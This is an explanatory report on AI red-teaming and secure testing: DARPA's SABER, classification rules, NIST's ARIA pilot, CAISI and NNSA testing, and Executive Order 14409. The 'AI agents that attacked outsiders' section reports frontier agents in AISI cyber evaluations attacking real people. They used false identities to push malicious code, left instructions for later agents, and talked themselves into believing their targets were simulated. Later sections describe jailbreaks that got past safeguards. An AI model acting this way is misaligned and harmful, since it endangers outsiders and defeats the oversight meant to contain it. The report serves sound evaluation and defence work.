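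Both teams have a stake in what the record of an exercise shows, and in SABER the red team may also have broken into the computers that store it. It is safest to send each entry immediately to a recorder that only the controller can reach and that can't overwrite old entries.

A hash chain adds a check that doesn't depend on trusting the controller. The recorder calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

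hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint of entry n. Altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone with control of the whole log could recalculate them all, so the recorder should give both teams the newest fingerprint every few minutes. If the log no longer matches a fingerprint that either team has kept, someone has changed the record.

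The chain proves only that an entry has not changed since the recorder received it. If the red team has altered the vehicle's software, the vehicle may have reported a false speed from the start. The separate cameras beside the track guard against that.

### AI agents that attacked outsiders

In SABER, people attack an AI system, whereas in a cyber evaluation of a frontier model, the AI attacks a simulated network. It works as an agent, choosing and carrying out a long series of steps by itself. The organisers therefore have to contain the system under test as well as the attack.

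AISI failed to do so in July 2026. According to AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

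AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' usual filters for blocking dangerous cyber activity. The agents ran on virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out, but almost nothing protected outsiders from them.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts,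 and later agents found and used them.

AISI also couldn't restore the starting state, because the agents had left things on the public internet. It could delete a virtual machine after each run, but it couldn't delete an account on somebody else's website. It eventually needed help from GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove the leftovers. When a site allows internet access, the internet becomes part of its range, and the site can't reset it.

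AISI stopped the runs effectively but was slow to detect the problem. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the alert came in on the morning of 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving the system, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself. AISI had good enough records to search all 122 runs afterwards, but by then the agents had contacted strangers.

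The rules of engagement were also flawed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the correct instructions for solving the task.

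Better wording in the prompt might not have been enough to prevent the attacks. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, reports later details from AISI and Anthropic in its article *Claude Mythos 5*. The attacks were no less frequent when AISI's researchers made it clear that the target was a real person outside the evaluation, and the model often reasoned its way to the false conclusion that its targets were simulated. This is a strong reason not to make the prompt the main barrier, although it doesn't prove that a prohibition would fail, because stating that a person is real is weaker than forbidding an attack on them. Such false conclusions also make it less reliable to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because an agent that believes its victim is imaginary will describe a harmful act as harmless.

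Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports a different kind of failure at Anthropic. The company disclosed in July that it had reviewed 141,006 cyber-evaluation runs and found three incidents in which misconfigured test environments let its models reach the internet and break into three real organisations. The prompts had indicated that the models had no internet access. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but a company that runs this many evaluations will encounter even very rare failures. Anthropic was relying on a barrier that wasn't there, and only a test of the barrier itself would have revealed this. AISI had misjudged a risk it knew it was taking, so a review of the test plan might have caught its mistake.

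### What testers changed afterwards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its evaluations. With this first phase complete, AISI could resume most of its evaluation work. It had earlier promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which addresses the faulty prompts. It had also said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

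In August, AISI said that testers would have to justify internet access each time instead of having it by default, and that it was building finer network controls into its ranges. An agent might then be able to fetch a tool from an approved site but not post a message there. Punto Informatico reported a stricter policy, under which AISI would run future evaluations without internet access. Irregular, which had provided Anthropic's test environment, had the same type of failure when it tested OpenAI's models. It has since added safeguards, according to a statement from OpenAI quoted by Help Net Security.

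National cyber-security agencies have begun to turn these lessons into general advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to give agents few permissions and short-lived credentials, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI's experience supports that warning.

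Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has proposed two four-level scales, according to the technology news site DIGIT. One runs from unrestricted network access to no outside access, with the model hosted locally. The other runs from an agent that shares a computer with unrelated work to one with its own separate hardware. The centre also recommends several layers of isolation, in case an agent finds a flaw in one, and regular checks that they still work. Two scales are sensible because AISI's July evaluation would have scored much better on the isolation of its computers than on its network restrictions.

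SABER could easily reach the top level of the network scale with its perception models, because they are small enough to run on the vehicle or drone. Frontier models usually run in their developers' data centres, so a government tester can reach that level with one only if the developer agrees to install it on the tester's own computers.

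## Classification rules and what they do to an exercise

SABER's security classification guide sets the classification level of the red team's network at each event. It also determines what contractors may write on an ordinary laptop, who may see their results and what they may publish. These rules keep enemies from getting attacks that work, but they slow the red team down and exclude some people who could help.

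### Levels of secrecy

US officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, which defines three levels by the harm a leak could do. They mark information CONFIDENTIAL if they expect a leak to damage national security, SECRET if the damage would be serious, and TOP SECRET if it would be exceptionally grave. The government also restricts who may have controlled unclassified information (CUI) and how they must store it.

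Some classified information is kept in a restricted compartment, for example because it comes from an intelligence source, and only people admitted to that compartment may see it. Classified information outside these compartments is called "collateral", and DARPA describes SABER as a "Secret collateral program". Under Bastian's solicitation, contractors are expected to do unclassified, CUI and SECRET work.

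A classification guide lists the sensitive facts about a programme and the classification level of each. SABER's guide is controlled unclassified information (CUI), so outsiders can't check which facts it restricts or at what level. Bidders had to request it by 31 March 2025, 19 days after DARPA posted the solicitation, and send proof that their computer security had undergone an official assessment. DARPA urged them to read the guide before writing even a short abstract of their proposal, but the abstracts were due on the same day as the requests.

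A tear line marks where staff can split a document so that people not cleared for all of it can still receive part of it. Bastian's slides show a "classified tear line" and a "CUI tear line" across the programme's structure, with no explanation of either. Presumably the first separates SECRET work from CUI, and the second separates CUI from work that contractors may share with researchers elsewhere.

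The invented finding below shows how one result might read at each classification level. The levels are guesses, since SABER's guide may set different boundaries between them.

| Level | What the report could state |
|---|---|
| SECRET | Pattern 14 on a board eight metres before a bend cut the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 12 km/h, because its camera adjusts too slowly to bright sun |
| CUI | Printed boards slowed a ground vehicle, and owners of similar vehicles should test their cameras in bright sun |
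| Unclassified | The red team tested printed boards against a ground vehicle |

The blue team needs the SECRET version to repair the camera. The owner of a similar vehicle could learn what to test from the CUI version, but a scientist could do very little with the unclassified one.

A weakness can be more sensitive than the vehicle that has it. DARPA publishes articles about its RACER vehicles, but an enemy who reads them still has to work out how to stop one. A tested board design saves the enemy that work. The board may stop every other vehicle that runs the same model, and it will work until somebody repairs the model, which SABER doesn't do. The executive order lists system vulnerabilities among the kinds of information officials may classify.

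Harmless facts can also become sensitive in combination. An enemy would learn nothing from just a photograph of a patterned board, or just the news that a vehicle stopped unexpectedly on a certain afternoon, but the two together are close to instructions for an attack. Officials may classify such a compilation even if every item in it is unclassified. This matters for SABER because its toolkit will bring together the attacks of several contractors.

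### What contractors need before they can start

DARPA told bidders that every event would be at least at CUI level, and probably higher. It also said that taking part in the events would require a SECRET clearance. Contractors therefore had to assume that everyone they sent would need one, even if part of an event ran at CUI level.

Each bidder had to show that at least three US citizens among its key managers held final SECRET clearances and that enough of its technical staff were cleared. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at private contractors, also has to approve their buildings and computers. Bidders needed a plan to get enough of their team's sites cleared to hold SECRET material within 90 days of the award, and had to show that they could have an accredited SECRET computer system by then. DARPA required the lead contractor to be able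 to store SECRET material before the award.

DCSA assesses contractors' computers under the Risk Management Framework, a procedure that other federal agencies also use (DCSA 2020). The contractor works out how sensitive the system is, chooses and installs protective measures, and submits them for assessment. An official then decides whether to authorise the system.

For the contracts that began on 1 February 2026, the 90 days ran out on 2 May, about a month before the first experiment on the published schedule. One bidder warned that DCSA could take more than six months to approve a new SCIF, a secure facility for intelligence material. A wait that long would have lasted into August, when the contractors' tools were due to appear for the first time.

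DARPA didn't confirm the six months, and the warning may not apply to SABER, because a SECRET collateral programme doesn't need a SCIF. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* lets contractors keep classified material in an approved safe, a vault or an open storage area built to a federal standard. A safe can hold an engineer's disc and is much quicker to install than a secure room. A contractor whose equipment is too big for a safe, such as a rack of servers or a two-metre board, could still face building work and a long wait.

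DARPA excluded techniques classified above SECRET, although bidders could mention their experience with them. The exclusion makes the programme cheaper and opens it to more companies. But the red team can't use the government's most closely guarded methods, while a hostile state might well use its own. The exercise could therefore underestimate what the most capable enemies can do to a vehicle, particularly through cyber attacks.

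The two awards with published figures each drew 51 bids, so the security requirements did not deter industry as a whole. Those figures don't include any university groups or small companies that read the requirements and decided not to bid.

### From a laptop to the event network and back

Suppose a contractor's engineer writes software that designs patterned boards. DARPA expected contractors to be able to do much of their research between events at the unclassified level, so she starts on an ordinary laptop and attacks a public perception model. If the classification guide treats her software as controlled unclassified information (CUI), the laptop has to meet the government's rules for CUI.

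To use the program at a SECRET event, she has to move it up to the event network. The Defense Security Service (2018), now DCSA, calls this "assured file transfer" and covers it in an appendix to its manual for contractors' computers. Usually, someone scans the file for malware, copies it onto a disc, records the transfer and loads the file onto the SECRET machine. If that machine could have written to the disc, the disc is now SECRET too and can't go back into the laptop.

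She might instead finish the program on a SECRET computer at her company, but it would then have to travel as classified material. The company can send it by an approved overnight delivery service or make her the courier. As courier, she carries a photo badge and a list of the items she is transporting, and the company checks the contents before she leaves and after she returns. She must keep the package with her at all times, except when it is stored overnight at an approved site that the company has arranged in advance. If airport staff want to open it, she must tell them that it contains classified information and that they can't. The rules also forbid her to discuss the work on an unsecured telephone, so she can't call a colleague from her hotel to ask why the program has crashed.

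A bidder told DARPA that DCSA must approve movements of classified material 30 days before an event. DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this, and the federal provisions on couriers set no such period. The requirement might come from a contract or from the separate rules for computer systems. Contractors would be wise to ask early, because a 30-day notice would take up the whole gap of about a month between the last ground-vehicle experiment and the first drone experiment.

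By the end of the event, the engineer has adjusted the program to the real vehicle's camera and recorded which designs slowed it down. Now she wants to take the improved version back to her laptop. This is much harder than bringing it in, because of a rule that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised for computers in the 1970s, in work for the US Air Force. Information may flow from level a to level b only if

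a ≤ b

where unclassified is lower than CUI and CUI is lower than SECRET. A file that moves up gains protection, and the main danger is malware, which a scanner can look for. A file that moves down loses protection, and if it contains a secret, nobody can undo the leak by deleting it. Someone who understands both the program and the classification guide therefore has to review the file first and decide that it contains nothing above the lower level.

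Some files are harder to review for release than others. A reviewer can read a page of plain text in minutes, but an image may carry hidden details such as where it was taken. If the program contains a neural network that the engineer trained at the event, the reviewer has to assess millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. An attacker might be able to extract the vehicle's camera pictures from those numbers, so a cautious reviewer would refuse to release the file.

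Rewriting the program from memory doesn't solve the problem. If the engineer learned at the event that stripes 40 cm wide work best, and that fact is SECRET, typing "40" into her laptop puts classified information on an unclassified computer. The Defense Security Service's manual has an appendix on cleaning up such spills.

The red team has about eight weeks between the baseline experiment and the second one. If a reviewer needs two weeks to release the baseline results, and getting the revised program onto the event network takes another week, the engineers lose more than a third of that time. They can avoid both delays by working on a SECRET computer at their own site, which is presumably why DARPA asked for one with enough computing power. But then only cleared staff can help, and any public software they need has to go through the upward transfer.

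The blue team has a similar problem if it wants to repair its model between events, most obviously by retraining it on pictures of the board that fooled it. If the team trains on unclassified computers, anyone with access could tell from a few hundred pictures of one pattern that the pattern mattered. The team could add pictures of many random patterns instead, which would hide the important one but might protect the vehicle less well. Or it could move the whole training set to a SECRET system and repeat the transfer whenever new pictures arrived.

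### Who can take part

Bastian's solicitation excludes foreign organisations and individuals. DARPA later said that U.S. permanent residents could take part in some capacity because they are legally "U.S. persons".

| Person | Role that DARPA's documents allow |
|---|---|
| US citizen with a SECRET clearance | All parts of the programme, including events |
| US citizen without a clearance | Unclassified research, if the guide allows it |
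| Permanent resident who isn't a citizen | Work outside the CUI and classified parts, but not as principal investigator |
| Any other foreign national | None |

DARPA was less strict in another answer, telling universities only to keep non-citizens away from the classified parts of the work. If permanent residents can't see controlled unclassified information (CUI) either, they can't read the guide they need to find out which work is open to them, because the guide is CUI.

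The ban is stricter than federal rules require. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the rules, foreign nationals may attend a classified gathering if they have an export licence, authority for the disclosure and a security assurance. DARPA could in principle have invited, say, a cleared British specialist this way. But doing the paperwork for each person before eight short events would have been a burden, and the programme has a limited budget.

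Secrecy also makes it harder to use remote testers, whom DARPA had already discouraged. Anyone attacking the vehicle from home would need an accredited SECRET computer and an approved place to keep it.

DARPA must review and approve any publication about the programme, which is a further obstacle for university researchers. According to the solicitation, either the work will probably reveal how military systems perform or bidders can't meet the goals through fundamental research, the kind whose results scientists normally publish. Doctoral students who need papers to graduate take a considerable risk by joining. Some of the academics who know most about attacks on perception models may stay away for that reason.

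The review could also distort what the public learns. DARPA is most likely to release papers on attacks that reveal little about real vehicles, such as those against public models, and to hold back papers on attacks that worked in the field. Someone who reads only the published papers could then conclude that physical attacks rarely succeed, even if SABER found that they often do.

### The public pilot of 2024

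In September and October 2024, NIST ran a far more open exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, for the pilot of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone aged 18 or over living in the United States could enrol, and that 457 people did. A participant's blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, puts the number above 500. Participants worked online and needed no clearance.

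Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The red team tried to make chatbots give away the plots of television series, suggest meals that broke a dietary restriction, or confidently state false travel information. NIST (2025) explained in its instructions that these harmless tasks stood in for serious ones. A plot spoiler, for example, represented private, proprietary or dangerous information. A chatbot could also fail by withholding something it was allowed to reveal, so it couldn't succeed by refusing every question.

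NIST's annotators labelled 508 conversations from the pilot according to whether the chatbot had spoiled a television series. The conversations included ordinary use and fixed test prompts as well as attacks. The initial judgements include 185 violations, 445 non-violations and 111 where the annotator could not decide. A smaller set of calibrated judgements contains 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations make up 29% of the clear answers in the initial set and 18% in the calibrated set. Neither figure is the red team's success rate, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the judge, even for a question this narrow.

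The red team didn't always find more risk than a short list of fixed prompts. On NIST's ten-point scale, where a higher score means more risk, the travel application scored 2.88 under attack and 0.72 with the fixed prompts. The meal planner scored 3.39 under attack and 6.30 with the fixed prompts, some of which were awkward requests, such as one for burgers "the more raw, the better". Since NIST published the prompts and the scores, anyone can investigate why the meal planner scored worse with the fixed prompts. Nobody outside SABER will be able to investigate a surprising result from its range in the same way unless DARPA releases the data.

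The 30 best participants were then invited to a second, in-person exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October. They attacked systems from four owners, including a video-avatar generator and software that answers questions about documents. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports, citing WIRED, that the participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A red team restricted to cleared US citizens would have a smaller pool of people who speak such languages. The participant who wrote *Red Teaming 2* has a doctorate in the humanities and broke models with ordinary language, a skill that a defence contractor might not think to hire for.

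Although the exercise was open to the public, the full report on the vulnerabilities was never published, as the same participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025). According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter said that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so the reason remains unconfirmed. Nobody seems to have claimed that the report was classified.

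In the pilot, NIST had access to the applications only through a programming interface, so participants couldn't poison the training data, alter the weights or put a board in front of a camera. Spoilers are also an imperfect substitute for dangerous secrets. A developer might train a model to withhold weapons information much more strictly than television plots, or the model might reveal weapons information more readily if it is easier to coax out in small pieces. To test with real weapons information, organisers need people who can tell whether an answer is correct, and those people often can't discuss it with volunteers. Governments run such tests of frontier models in classified settings.

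### When to publish a weakness

Supporters of secrecy can point out that the usual way of disclosing security flaws doesn't work well for SABER. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser normally tells the company first and publishes after the company has had time to fix it. This works because a fix is usually possible and reaches users quickly. But retraining a perception model on one board may leave it vulnerable to the next, and a published design could work against other vehicles whose owners haven't heard of it. Outsiders also can't help much with repairs without the vehicle or its model.

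Supporters of openness can reply that an enemy may find the weakness anyway, while secrecy removes the pressure to repair it. The strength of this reply depends on two quantities, the enemy's chance of finding the weakness alone and the amount by which publication speeds up the repair. If the owner takes R years to repair a weakness in secret, and the enemy discovers such weaknesses at a rate of λ per year, the enemy can exploit it for an average of

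R − (1 − e^(−λR)) / λ

years before the repair. Suppose that a secret repair takes three years, while publication would force the owner to finish in one. The enemy then has the whole year to exploit a published weakness.

| Enemy's chance of finding the weakness in a given year | Average time exposed if secret | Time exposed if published |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 12 months |
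| 40% | 18 months | 12 months |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the answer can differ between a military vehicle and a commercial chatbot. Millions of people can experiment with a chatbot, so someone will probably find a weakness soon, and the developer can often update the model for everyone at once. Few people can experiment with a military vehicle, and if publication wouldn't speed up the repair, secrecy always gives the shorter exposure. An owner could do better than either option by keeping the weakness secret and accepting a firm repair deadline from someone with the authority to enforce it.

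The calculation leaves out people who need the information for other reasons. Carmakers use cameras and laser scanners much like those on a military vehicle, and SABER's findings could help them protect drivers. Allied armies may be buying similar drones. A CUI report would reach some of these groups without revealing the exact attack, if DARPA were willing to write one and they were eligible to receive it.

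Openness also brings in people who would never work for a defence contractor. Kennedy and colleagues, several of them from Humane Intelligence, argue that a public red team reflects the values and circumstances of the people who will use a system. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the Pentagon has tried the method too. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that a crowdsourced exercise by Humane Intelligence found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases in language models for military medicine. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has since helped to run a large public competition, described in its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. All of these exercises tested language models, which a crowd can attack from anywhere, so they don't show that a crowd could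 help test a vehicle on a guarded range.

The accountability argument applies to both kinds of system. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, but someone who can't read a report can't tell whether officials have obeyed the order. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, made a similar point about frontier AI. She wants a civilian agency to oversee it, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

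Cleared reviewers from outside SABER could meet part of this need by checking the records of each run without revealing anything to an enemy, although scientists would still have to take the reviewers' word for the result. DARPA could also publish the weights in its effectiveness score, the number of runs it counted and its reasons for leaving any out, none of which would help an enemy design a board.

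## Testing commercial frontier models in classified settings

The company that owns a commercial frontier model normally decides whether the government may test it before release. SABER's planners can set their own rules because the vehicle's developers already do research for the government. CAISI has to negotiate with companies, which can refuse to take part or limit what evaluators do with the model.

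The threat is also different. SABER's red team tries to make a vehicle fail, while national security testers of a frontier model often play a customer who wants help with something dangerous, such as designing a nuclear weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The model can work exactly as its developer intended and still be dangerous, so evaluators want to know how much more this customer could do with the model than with a search engine and a textbook.

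When a commercial frontier model is tested in a classified setting, the questions may be more secret than the model, which millions of people may be using within a month. A good question about weapon design has to name a specific, difficult step, so a foreign engineer who got hold of the questions would learn which steps American experts consider hardest, and the answer key would explain how to do them. The developer shouldn't see the questions either, because it could train the model to refuse only those questions without changing anything else.

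### CAISI's agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements that gave the government access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST, CAISI's parent institute, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated. NIST didn't name the earlier partners, but they are presumably OpenAI and Anthropic.

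By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. NIST gave no breakdown, so it is unclear, for instance, whether the total includes CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek, which Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* also mentions.

Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes. CAISI needs them because its own staff can't be expected to have the same knowledge as specialists at a nuclear-weapons laboratory.

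| Question | What NIST has made public |
|---|---|
| When do evaluators get the model? | Before release, and also afterwards |
| Which version do they get? | "Frequently" one with reduced or removed safeguards |
| Who tests it? | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies |
| Do they test it in classified settings? | The agreements support this, but NIST has not listed any such tests |
| Do they get the weights, or only send queries? | Nothing |
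| Where do the weights sit during a classified test? | Nothing |
| What happens if they find a danger? | The agreements support "voluntary product improvements" |

Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements support classified testing, which doesn't mean they require it. The announcement also doesn't mention any power to delay a release.

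### Models without safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests and add separate filters that block dangerous conversations. Both safeguards make it harder to measure the model's knowledge.

Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 questions about breaking into computers and get four useful answers. The model may not know the other answers, or it may know them and refuse. If the same model gives 70 useful answers without safeguards, the safeguards are doing nearly all the work, and the developer should worry about anyone who finds a way around them. If it gives only six, the model is simply not much help to an intruder. (The numbers are invented.)

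The version without safeguards shows what a customer could get from the model if every protection failed. It also shows roughly what a thief could get, since someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and train away the refusals. But it doesn't show how hard the protections are to defeat. Evaluators need the finished product to test that, and the developer may still be working on the filters when the government gets early access.

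In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested finished products. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of the four models without the developers' knowledge. They asked two of the models for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards on all four sometimes refused requests or suspended the account. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators still obtained usable information from each model in less than 12 hours, and that GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

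GAO's result is better evidence about the safeguards than about how much the models contributed. The investigators assembled the plans themselves and also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from, since a plan that an investigator could have written from library books would be weak evidence against the model. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products.

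### Secrets on both sides

In a classified test, the company must protect its weights and its users' data, and the government its questions and findings. A company can transfer its model to a classified system, but the government can't simply transfer the results to an unclassified one.

Classified test results are hard to act on because most of the people who have to fix the model lack clearances. Suppose evaluators discover that a model correctly explains a secret step in making a nuclear weapon. If they show the conversation to the developer's engineers, they reveal the secret to people who aren't cleared to know it. If they say only that the model has a problem with nuclear weapons information, the engineers won't know what to change. The engineers also can't check for themselves whether a change worked.

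Where the model runs determines whose secrets are more exposed. If it runs in the developer's data centre, every classified question has to leave the government's network, and a copy may remain in the developer's logs. If it runs on a classified government system, the questions stay on that system, but the weights leave the company. Answering questions doesn't change the weights, so the government can keep the logs and delete the model afterwards. But if evaluators train the model further on classified material, the retrained model has to stay classified.

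Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A classified network may well be better protected than a company's own, but the company keeps its original copy of the weights, so a second copy on the government's network still gives thieves another target. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

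### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

The best-documented attempt to solve this problem is a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could use it for purposes such as developing weapons. The pilot was due to continue until February 2025 with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

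NNSA ran the tests in a top secret environment, with help from Anthropic's existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. The model presumably ran on computers inside it, since top secret networks are separate from the internet, but neither partner has said who held the model's weights.

The findings have stayed secret. Anthropic had disclosed none by November 2024, according to Firstpost, and its later account, Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, describes a tool that came out of the work instead of what the testers found. After a year of red-teaming, the partners built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. They divided the work so that Anthropic's staff never needed the classified material:

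1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an innocent one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more test prompts from them. It did not use real conversations, because that would have exposed its users' data.
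4. Anthropic ran the classifier on the test prompts, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. The partners then improved the classifier and repeated the test.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These are the company's own figures, although NNSA confirmed the labels.

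If the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts. Even with no errors on those 80, the classifier could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless conversations, at the usual 95% confidence level.

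Even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong in real use, because hardly anyone is trying to build a bomb. If one in 1,000 screened conversations is a real attempt and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then out of 100,000 conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 real attempts and flag 999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

Anthropic saw false alarms once it began using the classifier on some of its traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but a careful weapon designer would try to sound like a student.

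A more basic limitation is that uncleared staff can design the classifier to catch only the signs on the shared list. If NNSA had to leave a sign off the list because describing it would reveal a secret, the classifier may miss the conversations that worry NNSA most. NNSA could measure this gap by running the finished classifier on its classified questions and telling Anthropic only the percentage missed, but neither partner has reported doing this.

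### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. The final order gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier version.

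The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Through the framework, developers can ask whether their model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early.

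Under the order, the government gets access to a model at most 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners, who may receive it well before the public does. News reports often describe the order, slightly misleadingly, as asking for models 30 days before release. If a company wants to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September at the earliest. The order also states that it should not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or approval before release.

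It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful with biological weapons could fall outside it. CAISI's agreements cover national-security risks more generally. The order doesn't mention CAISI by name, but it requires the lead agencies to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. Officials have not explained publicly how the order and CAISI's agreements fit together.

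The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. This slightly overstates the director's power, since the order makes three agencies responsible for benchmarking. But the director belongs to that group and makes the final decision, so the concern is reasonable. SABER's government team has a similar double role when it assesses its own attacks.

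The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they depend for money on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI companies. They could therefore resist pressure from a developer more easily than pressure from the NSA, whose decisions they would be checking.

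A voluntary system also works only if companies join it. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The same administration has also shown that it will use compulsion. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) reports that the administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model on security grounds. Other developers might decide to cooperate early to avoid a surprise order, but they might also conclude that they could quickly lose a product if they show officials a dangerous capability.

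### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said they had met the deadline. But Wang (2026) noted on 4 August, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the White House didn't release the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it.

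The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public copy seems to have appeared since. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. The little the public knows about the reviews comes from the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

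The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and the results. An enemy who knew which attacks the NSA tests for could work out what the agency fears, and a list of what an unreleased model can break into would help anyone who later got access to the model. Semafor adds that the reviews may give the government a head start on offensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and the order promises them confidentiality.

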